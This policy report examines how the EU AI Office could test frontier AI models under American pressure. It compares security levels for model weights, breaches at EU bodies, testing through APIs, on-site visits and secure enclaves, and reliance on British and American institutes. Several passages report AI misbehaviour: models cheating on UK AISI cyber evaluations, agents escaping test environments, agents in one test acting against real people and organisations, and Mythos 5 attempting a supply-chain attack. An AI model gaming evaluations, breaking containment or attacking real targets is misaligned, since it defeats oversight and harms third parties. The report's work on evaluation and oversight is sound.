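The clearest sign that trade policy can affect EU digital enforcement comes from competition law. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a fine against Google after Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič reportedly objected, while the EU was waiting for lower American tariffs on cars. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

The evidence that American pressure changed the AI Act is weaker. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that EU officials had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration. The amendments of July 2026 postponed many duties, but mostly those for high-risk uses such as recruitment software. They did not change the start date for enforcement against frontier developers, and they gave the AI Office additional powers. European companies and governments had also lobbied for the delays, so American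 pressure was at most one of several causes.

Calcara and Meyers (2026) argue in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that commitments meant to avoid higher American tariffs and export controls shape European AI policy. They cite promised chip purchases and European investment in the United States. These examples are good evidence that Washington influences what Europe buys, but they don't show that the AI Office has become more lenient with anyone.

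The timing of the first enforcement steps counts against the claim. The AI Office's powers took effect nine days after Trump's July threat, and it sent its first questionnaires within the following month. On 31 August, the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. The next day, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, the United States urged governments not to create new AI rules or regulators (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

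The Commission denies that it trades away enforcement. After Trump's threat in August 2025, a spokeswoman said that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory. The Commission describes the July 2026 amendments as part of a simplification programme that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised before Trump returned to office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Commissioner Virkkunen acknowledged American opposition to international AI rules but said that the EU would keep enforcing its own.

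The Commission would make these statements in either case, so its actions are better evidence. By late November, the AI Office was not publicly known to have done more than send questions. Political caution could explain the slow start, but so could the office's shortage of staff.

There is no good public evidence so far that American pressure has changed a decision under the AI Act's rules for frontier models. The public might not see such a change, because the Commission doesn't announce evaluations it decides not to open. The questionnaires were also the easiest step it could take. Demanding access that Washington had told a company to refuse would be a much harder test of the Commission's independence.

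## Protecting a model while a foreign regulator examines it

If the Commerce Department refused a licence for an AI Office evaluation, it would probably cite security, with some justification. Spies could trick or bribe each additional official with a login, and every extra copy of a model is another that thieves could steal. How much an evaluation adds to the risk depends mainly on the level of access and on whether anyone can undo the damage.

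### What could go wrong at each level of access

Theft of the weights is the worst outcome because nobody can reverse it. Theft is mainly a danger if the regulator holds a copy. The American research institute RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

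Dangerous test results can leak even when a regulator has shallower access, such as confidential documents or an API with the safeguards off. A tester who looks for ways past the safeguards ends up with a list of them, and one who tests hacking ability may end up with working attacks. The developer can block a known jailbreak or cancel a stolen login, but an attack on a hospital's software stays dangerous until the hospital installs a fix.

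Even ordinary API access carries some risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, warn that intruders can use seemingly low-risk access to reach something more valuable. They list stolen logins, logins that still work after an evaluation ends, and querying a model at scale to train a rival. Their Google-funded report covers private evaluators, not regulators, but a login stolen from a regulator would be just as useful to an intruder.

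Foreign intelligence services could place or recruit someone at any level. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. A spy in the AI Office would learn little with only a customer's login, but could memorise training methods after reading about them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some methods. Because the AI Office relies on outside experts, it has more people to vet.

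### What protection against a capable state requires

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. To set them, it interviewed 32 experts and asked for estimates of how feasible each of 38 attacks was for five classes of attacker. RAND assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it prevents.

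The examples in the table are adapted from *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which applies RAND's classes of attacker to remote testing.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example during a remote evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Someone finds an access key that a tester posted online by mistake |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A fake email tricks a tester into revealing her login |
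| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Outsiders find login details that a tester stored carelessly |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hackers exploit a known flaw that the evaluator has not fixed |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A state uses an undiscovered flaw to enter the evaluator's network and steal the weights |

Only eight of the 38 attacks seemed out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states. A regulator worried only about criminals would still have to defend against most of the list. States are harder to stop because they can combine many methods and wait. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, so a regulator might not know that a model had been stolen until long afterwards.

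Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection against the most capable states. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's weights report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which suggests that he doesn't expect companies to reach it alone.

No regulator or frontier developer is publicly known to have reached SL5, and the Commission isn't known to have published a security level for the AI Office's systems. This is a strong reason not to send the office a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse it a login, because RAND designed the levels to protect weights, and with a login the weights would stay with the developer.

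### Break-ins at EU bodies

In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA) while it was assessing COVID-19 vaccines. They accessed documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application on one of the agency's servers. According to BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), neither company's own systems were breached in the incident.

The agency said that the attack was limited to one IT application, but some of the documents were online by January, according to *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (Oakes, 2021). They included confidential November emails about the vaccine assessments, and EMA said that the hackers had altered some of these in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that the breach also involved Word files, PDFs, presentations and the agency's peer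 review comments. *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, cites a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that Russian and Chinese hackers had gained access.

The case is good evidence for the developers' main fear, because the hackers got a company's files by attacking its regulator. There is no public evidence that a competitor used the files to make a vaccine. Someone who stole the AI Office's test transcripts could also alter them, as happened with the emails, to make a model look more dangerous than it is. Confidentiality rules could then make it hard for the Commission to publish the originals in reply.

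The Commission had a large breach in March 2026. CERT-EU (2026), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, reports that attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. They very likely got it through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanning tool, which the Commission had installed through its normal updates. The first alerts came five days later.

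The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the service that hosts EU websites, and a criminal group published it on 28 March. The data included names, email addresses and some email content, and may have come from at least 29 other EU bodies as well as the Commission. According to SecurityWeek, this was the second breach the Commission confirmed that year, after the February intrusion.

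The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected, and it probably would not keep a frontier model in a public website's account. The breach is therefore weak evidence of how secure its best-protected systems are. However, the stolen key also gave control over other Commission accounts, though CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them. A large model would be harder to copy unnoticed than the stolen data was, since the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 15 times as much space.

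### The developers' own record

Developers have had serious security failures too. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. RAND counts one or arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports on LLaMA and a Mistral model.

Hurel and colleagues describe two other cases. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the hardware and software the company uses to train AI. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder publicly accessible online that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also failed to keep their agents inside test environments, although those incidents were not thefts of a model.

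The developers' known failures are at least as serious for AI security as the EU's. No regulator is publicly known to have leaked the weights of a closed frontier model, but this is weak evidence that regulators would keep weights secure, because none is publicly known to have held any.

A second copy would add risk even if the Commission were as careful as the developer. Suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then

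1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 per cent.

The real probabilities are unknown, but the argument holds for any copy that the regulator doesn't need. The LLaMA leak also supports it, because Meta lost control of the model after giving copies to outsiders.

### What Article 78 requires

Article 78 of the AI Act, in the text adopted in 2024, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It expressly protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" and must protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures".

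The article doesn't define "adequate", so a company can't tell whether the AI Office would protect a file against a foreign state or only against ordinary criminals. The company should ask before it sends anything sensitive. The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, so American officials might want to know who else could lawfully see a document once the Commission had it.

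The same article gives European police, immigration and asylum authorities stronger protection. If one of them develops certain high-risk AI systems itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or any copy. A foreign developer has no such right, but it could propose the same terms for its most sensitive files, and the Commission would find it hard to argue that they are unworkable.

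### Testing through the provider's API

API access avoids creating a second copy because the model stays on the provider's servers. The AI Office can test how the model behaves with or without safeguards, and a special API can also show some of its internal activity. Under the published US rules as of early December 2026, ordinary questions and answers probably don't count as an export, but the June order treated access itself as one. The provider can cut off access at any time, and the US government can order it to.

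The provider can also see the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions sent through an API reach the provider in plain text. The provider may promise not to keep them, but the tester has to trust that promise. The Commission can require a provider to disable logging, although it would have trouble checking compliance from Brussels.

Keeping test questions secret matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A developer that stores the AI Office's questions with its other records could later train on them accidentally.

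A dishonest provider could also alter the test by recognising the AI Office's login and sending the Office's questions to a more cautious version of the model. No provider is publicly known to have done this to a regulator, but developers do choose which version to show. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one frontier developer tried 27 private variants on a public ranking site and then published the best scorer.

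The AI Office could catch some substitutions by asking the same questions through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers. This doesn't work for a version of the model with its safeguards off, because customers can't buy it. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. But if the provider's own server calculates the hash, a dishonest provider could send the right code while running a different model.

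### Sending vetted staff to an American site

Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the most secure format, because the weights and training data never leave the developer's control. But they call it unfeasible for now, because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and governments may see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty or as possible spies. Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits until governments agree on a more formal arrangement.

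On a visit, the AI Office could see things it can't learn by querying a model through an API, such as source code, incident logs and how staff set up a test. Evaluators could also interview the engineers separately and compare their accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the visiting team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

The visitors' equipment is a security risk. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A sensible developer would make visitors leave their electronics outside and work on its own computers. That protects the weights, but because the developer controls those computers, it could watch the evaluators or show them a different model.

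The company could end the visit, at the risk of a European fine. The US government could stop it earlier by refusing visas or requiring a licence. A visit also fits the published definition of an export better than API access does, because showing a foreign official controlled source code in California is a deemed export. The case for requiring a licence gets stronger as the official learns more about how the model works.

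### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues use one to hide the tester's questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the tester. The test works like this:

1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip signs a hash of the software running on it.
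2. Both sides check that the hash matches the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the model, and the tester uploads the questions, over encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code the other wants to run. It may hide parts of its own code if these can use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

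UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software, ran the first pilot for frontier model testing in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in place. The test used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The pilot showed that a government body and a company could jointly control a test, but neither had real secrets at stake.

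The second pilot, which Trask and colleagues described in November 2026, did involve real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights it doesn't publish. AVERI, an American institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and biological weapons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

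The tests ran successfully on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such protection adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required. They found that lawyers and code reviews were a bigger obstacle than computing power. They don't report how the model scored, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

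It also fell short of the full design. Replacing the proprietary parts of Google's software would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted a setup in which it couldn't inspect or restrict all the code. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the full design would require. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or OpenMined.

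A frontier model would be much harder to test this way. The pilot used one H100 chip, while Kimi K3's compressed weights alone would need at least 18. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves spread across many machines as the next step.

If the full design worked at that scale, it would largely prevent a provider from watching or altering a test, because the AI Office would know which software had run and the developer wouldn't see the questions. The office would still need proof that customers were using the same model. Beers and Toner list protection against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one as a possible future feature.

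Requiring both sides to approve the code also gives the developer a veto. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important tests they would rather decline. Article 92 of the AI Act could do this in Europe, because the Commission could treat an unjustified refusal to approve a test as a refusal of access.

Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off. If the AI Office starts it, the developer cannot switch it off directly, but the cloud company could presumably still shut down the machine. In the second pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and Intel and Nvidia supplied the chips, so a European regulator worried about American interference would have been relying on American companies for all three.

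An enclave in the United States keeps the weights in the country and the source code hidden from the tester, which weakens the argument that anything has been exported. It wouldn't satisfy an order like the one of June 2026, because a foreign official would still be using the model. American officials might even prefer an ordinary API, because with an enclave the developer couldn't tell them what the foreign official had asked. The two sides could agree to release only the scores, to keep any working attacks inside the enclave. But then the AI Office couldn't check the scoring by reading the answers, which is how AVERI's staff checked it in the pilot.

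### The EU's planned testing platform

ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are building a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. Techzine reports that it is due by the end of 2026. As of early December, it isn't publicly known to have opened. It also isn't known whether closed models would run on the platform itself or testers would connect to them over a network.

With a network connection, the platform could keep the testers' records and any attacks the model produced away from other systems, which would address part of the developers' concern about leaks. But the AI Office could verify no more than it could through any other API, the provider could still cut the connection, and the export question would be the same.

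If the weights were on the platform, European testers could study the model's internals and repeat tests without the provider watching. Neither the developer nor the US government could switch off the copy. Sending it to Europe would clearly be an export, though under the published rules of early December 2026 it probably wouldn't need a licence. The platform would also become a target for foreign intelligence services and need protection close to SL5.

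An enclave on the platform might be a compromise. The Commission would control the off switch, and the testers couldn't read the developer's weights. American rules exempt some end-to-end encrypted transfers of technology and software, but the enclave has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so BIS could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. The developer would also have to trust that nobody could extract the weights from chips in a European building, and breaking into protected hardware is one of the 38 attacks RAND lists.

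Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 raise none of these problems, because anyone can already download them. The platform will probably be most useful for those models at first.

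## Whether European regulators can rely on American and British evaluations

The AI Office could avoid needing its own access to the models, and much of the argument over export licences, by using test results that the British or American government already has. UK AISI and CAISI have tested many of the leading American models, often before release. But neither works for the AI Office, and in September 2026 UK AISI did not have access to one of the models a European regulator would most want to know about.

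### UK AISI

UK AISI has no statutory right to see any model. It is a government research body set up in 2023, and developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some of the testing starts early; Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

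The British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025, which RUSI sees as a sign of a wider turn towards national security. Its work still extends beyond security. Besides testing models' abilities in hacking and biology, it has studied whether they persuade or flatter people and whether they admit to being machines. But much of this is general research that doesn't show the AI Office whether a particular company has met its obligations.

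UK AISI publishes summaries of many of its evaluations, papers on methods, and its own testing software. Developers normally see more detail than the public does.

### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency in the US Commerce Department, and also depends on voluntary agreements. In a June 2025 statement, the department told CAISI to evaluate national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An American official could easily describe an AI Office investigation as such regulation, so CAISI would have a conflict if it supplied the evidence for one.

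In August, the White House finished the voluntary testing framework promised in June's executive order, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The AI Office therefore couldn't tell from public documents which models CAISI was supposed to test, or how.

CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and grown closer to the White House. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, cites two former officials who said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an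 eighth of UK AISI's.

A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A European court would want to know whether anyone there could change the centre's findings, even if closer ties brought it more money and attention, as some people think they could.

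CAISI is still active. In October it issued guidance on AI incidents with two American security agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It also helped the company Scale AI develop DualChem, a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway.

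The AI Office could use a finding like that to ask developers about their chemical safeguards, but the finding would be harder to use as proof. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't train on them, and Meta, which also provides models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. The Commission's independence rules for its own experts would probably exclude Scale.

### How UK AISI lost early access and got it back

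Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, as the press reported that month. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying the Financial Times, called this the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The best confirmation comes from UK AISI, which wrote in a September letter, quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

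Anthropic did not tell UK AISI why it declined to submit Mythos 5.1, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Later in September, several outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A White House request would explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but it can't have been a complete ban at the start of September, because UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that week.

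On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI had kept its early access and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit describes this as a reversal of American policy after British lobbying. Narayan didn't list all the models, so it isn't publicly known whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

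The British minister was describing Britain's own access. If the AI Office relied on UK AISI, it would depend on an institute that gets its access from American companies, which can lose Washington's permission to provide it. In September, the AI Office would have had no British results for Mythos 5.1.

### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act doesn't prevent the AI Office from using a foreign government's test results as evidence, but it doesn't require the office to accept them. A good result in a British government evaluation doesn't create a presumption that a provider complies. Article 39 allows assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to do official work under the Act, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, and not for general-purpose models.

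If UK AISI has given a developer its findings, the AI Office can demand them from the developer under Article 91, so it might not need to ask UK AISI. The developer might answer that it promised UK AISI to keep them confidential, but a private promise doesn't normally excuse a company from a legal duty. UK AISI might respond to such demands by putting less in writing.

Using UK AISI's results to justify a fine would be harder. The provider could see the Commission's file and dispute the method, so somebody would have to explain how the test worked. If UK AISI refused to release the details, the Commission would have to defend a test it had not run and couldn't fully describe.

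The Commission could instead appoint a foreign institute to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 92 refers to the criteria in Article 68, which are expertise, independence from AI providers and the ability to work accurately and objectively. They don't require European nationality or independence from a foreign government. UK AISI clearly has the expertise. The Commission would need to check the institute's agreements with developers, since it must consider recent contracts, though getting free access to a model isn't the same as being paid by the company.

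UK AISI would have good reason to refuse to share its evaluations with the AI Office, because developers might then become as wary of it as they are of the AI Office. An American order restricting access by nationality would block British testers as well as European ones.

#### Exchanging confidential information

Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information abroad only with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have suitable confidentiality arrangements with the EU. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements.

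The word "regulatory" is a problem because neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. A broad reading would cover any public body that helps a government supervise AI. Under a narrow reading, the AI Office could share a developer's files with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which might be trying to block the Office's access, but not with the British testers who could help interpret them. The Commission could avoid this problem by appointing an institute as an expert, since the Act's confidentiality duties bind everyone who helps apply it.

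The EU has agreements with Britain and the United States on protecting classified information. A company's trade secrets are usually not classified, so the AI Office would probably need a new arrangement. As of early December 2026, no such arrangement with either country for the AI Act is publicly known.

The article matters less for information coming into the EU. The AI Office can receive a British report without an exchange agreement, but UK AISI would have to keep its promises to the developer. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, so CAISI's staff would need authorisation to send Brussels a report that contained them. If the report contained working attacks, the Commerce Department might also treat its transfer as an export.

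### What the Code of Practice accepts

Foreign institutes can contribute more easily through the Code of Practice. A signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model with systemic risk. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and suitable security. The Code doesn't exclude government bodies, so a test by UK AISI can count.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer that had always used UK AISI and then lost permission to do so couldn't immediately rely on the second exception, because it would first have to look for another evaluator, such as a private American one.

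RUSI points out that the Code doesn't define the "appropriate access" it calls for. A few days with a model could count as an external evaluation but be too short to find much. The AI Office therefore shouldn't treat a respected institute's name in a company's report as proof that the test was adequate. It needs to know what the institute received, for how long, and what the company refused to provide.

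### UK AISI's Mythos Preview report as evidence

UK AISI's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of whether European regulators can rely on British evaluations, because the institute published it soon after Anthropic announced the model and it covers a risk the AI Office cares about. The AI Office could not have demanded access to the model at that time, so this example assumes that the office is examining the same model after it has gone on sale in Europe.

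AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models. The institute tested it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, and on simulations, in which it has to chain many steps into one attack on a network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises and was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated company had no active defenders or security monitoring.

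| Subject | What UK AISI's report offers | What the AI Office would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Model version | The version available in April | Results for the version on sale in Europe |
| Safeguards | A measure of what the model can do, not of how well safeguards stop it | Tests of the product as customers get it, and attempts to get round its filters |
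| Method | The kinds of task, number of attempts and main limits | The test networks, software settings and scoring rules |
| Results | Success rates | Transcripts of what the model did in each attempt |

The table lists the four risks that signatories must assess under the Code. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers more of them, with sections on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and outside testing. But the card is the company's own account, which the AI Office is supposed to check.

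The Office could reuse the successful attacks with some confidence. If a model takes over a simulated network three times, it can do at least that much, whatever the exact success rate. The Office could also ask Anthropic how it responded to the finding and whether customers in Europe could get the same help. Failures are weaker evidence because models do better when testers let them use more computing power, as UK AISI has found.

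Even when a model passes a test, the result needs checking, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might, for example, find the answer in a badly protected file instead of breaking in. Only someone with the transcripts can tell how much of a score reflects the skill the test was meant to measure.

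Evaluation results also depend on the model version. UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed the same network attack in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. A regulator relying on the April report would not have known about these results.

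The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six is weak evidence that the newer version had improved. If both versions had a success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The second simulation is better evidence of improvement.

### Whether two institutes would get the same result

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview 73 per cent on expert-level tasks in April and 68.6 per cent in its later comparison with GPT-5.5. The set of tasks may have changed in between, but a regulator that set a limit at 70 per cent would still reach a different conclusion depending on which report it used.

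An international network of government AI institutes that includes the EU has run joint exercises to work out how its members should test models. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They assessed its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it had been given.

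The second exercise, which Singapore led in 2025, was larger. Participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader. An evaluation in English might therefore miss a weakness that users would encounter in another language.

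A third exercise followed in July 2025, with the European Commission among the participants. It tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, and UK AISI led the cyber part. The organisers focused more on methodological problems than on the models' scores, which was sensible for such new tests.

These exercises gave European and British officials practice with the same methods. But no network exercise is publicly known to have measured how far two institutes' results differ when each tests the same closed frontier model independently. The AI Office would need that measurement before it treated a British score as equivalent to its own. American and British testers evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, but a joint evaluation doesn't measure how closely independent results would agree.

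### How the EU and the United States learned to trust each other's drug inspections

Medicines offer the best precedent for properly relying on another government's evaluations. European and American inspectors used to visit the same drug factories to check the same things. A 1998 agreement was meant to end this duplication, but the two sides never finished the assessments it required, and its part on medicines never became fully operational.

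American and European drug regulators tried again in 2014. Officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) watched European inspectorates audit one another, starting with Sweden's, and reviewed each country's laws and rules on conflicts of interest. European officials assessed the FDA in return. In August 2017 the two sides signed a confidentiality commitment that allowed the FDA to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets.

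The new agreement began operating that November, when the FDA recognised the inspectorates of eight EU countries. It recognised the last of the 28, Slovakia's, in July 2019, five years after the first audits and 21 years after the original agreement.

The agreement covers inspections of how companies manufacture most human medicines. It initially left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, and the two sides added veterinary medicines only in 2023. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a drug, and either can inspect a factory if it has doubts.

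An agreement on AI would start from a much weaker position. Drug inspectors on both sides had legal powers and decades of shared manufacturing standards, whereas UK AISI and CAISI can't compel access, and there is no agreed standard for testing dangerous capabilities. Drug factories also change slowly enough for a year-old inspection to still be informative. But the AI Office could copy the audits, and it could audit one institute much faster than the FDA could audit 28 inspectorates.

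The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, built around an agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity checks, which the EU and the United States have promised to pursue. The group could help settle disputes over access, but recognising cybersecurity checks wouldn't mean recognising model evaluations. Calcara and Meyers considered a grand agreement on AI unfeasible in April 2026 and recommended regular talks and joint risk assessments instead. An arrangement with Britain alone looks more realistic.

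### The case for relying on them

UK AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and has built test networks that would take the AI Office a long time to reproduce. There are few qualified people to hire, so it makes little sense for two European governments to build the same tests.

One thorough evaluation also means fewer logins to models without safeguards, though this benefit depends on the tester's own security. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute deserves credit for reporting this, and it has since tightened its security, but the AI Office still couldn't assume that a dangerous test would be safe because it had been moved to London.

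Speed may be the strongest reason. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models then beat that trend. ENISA waited about five months from the first preview of Mythos until it could test a version. At the February rate, capabilities would have grown in that time by a factor of

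2^(5 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.1.

An imperfect British report in April would have been more useful for deciding what to ask than a perfect European one in September.

### The case against

The institutes' evaluations serve a different purpose from the AI Office's. UK AISI mostly studies what a model can do and how governments should prepare, while the AI Office must decide whether a company met its legal duties. A model's capabilities don't show whether its provider complied with the Act, since a provider can comply and still release a very dangerous model, or release a fairly weak one without testing it.

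Political control is a more serious objection to CAISI than to UK AISI. When Under Secretary Kessler defended the June order against Anthropic, he relied on a CAISI evaluation that outsiders can't check. A European regulator that relied on such a document would be taking the word of the government that had tried to restrict the model. Britain also has a conflict of interest, because its access to models depends on good relations with Washington and the developers. There is no public evidence that this dependence has changed any of UK AISI's findings, but it could affect which findings the institute publishes.

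Neither the American nor the British institute can compel a developer to let it test a model, so a company can withhold the very model that needs testing. The EU's AI Office can at least fine a company for refusing. If the Office stopped doing its own evaluations, it would give up this legal power, which the two institutes lack.

### When reliance would be defensible

The AI Office can accept bad news from a foreign institute more readily than good news. A British report that a model can take over a company's network is a reason to start asking questions, even if the method is partly secret. A report that found nothing shouldn't end an investigation unless the Office can see how hard the testers tried. For anything beyond a first warning, it should insist on these conditions:

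- The institute tested the risk in question, on the version sold in Europe or one that the provider can show is equivalent.
- The AI Office can read the full report, including the settings, failed attempts and transcripts, and can use the important parts in a case against the provider.
- The institute discloses what access it asked for, what the developer refused, and whether the developer or any government office could change or suppress the results.
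- European staff have watched the institute at work and repeated some of its tests.
- The AI Office can still run its own evaluation if the results are late, disputed or missing.

As of early December 2026, UK AISI could plausibly meet most of these conditions for cyberattacks if developers let it share the details. The AI Office could begin with an open-weight model, as the two institutes did with Kimi K3, because both sides could test the same files without anyone's permission and compare their scores. CAISI would fail at least the third condition, since it has stopped publishing its safety findings and outsiders don't know how much say the White House has over them.
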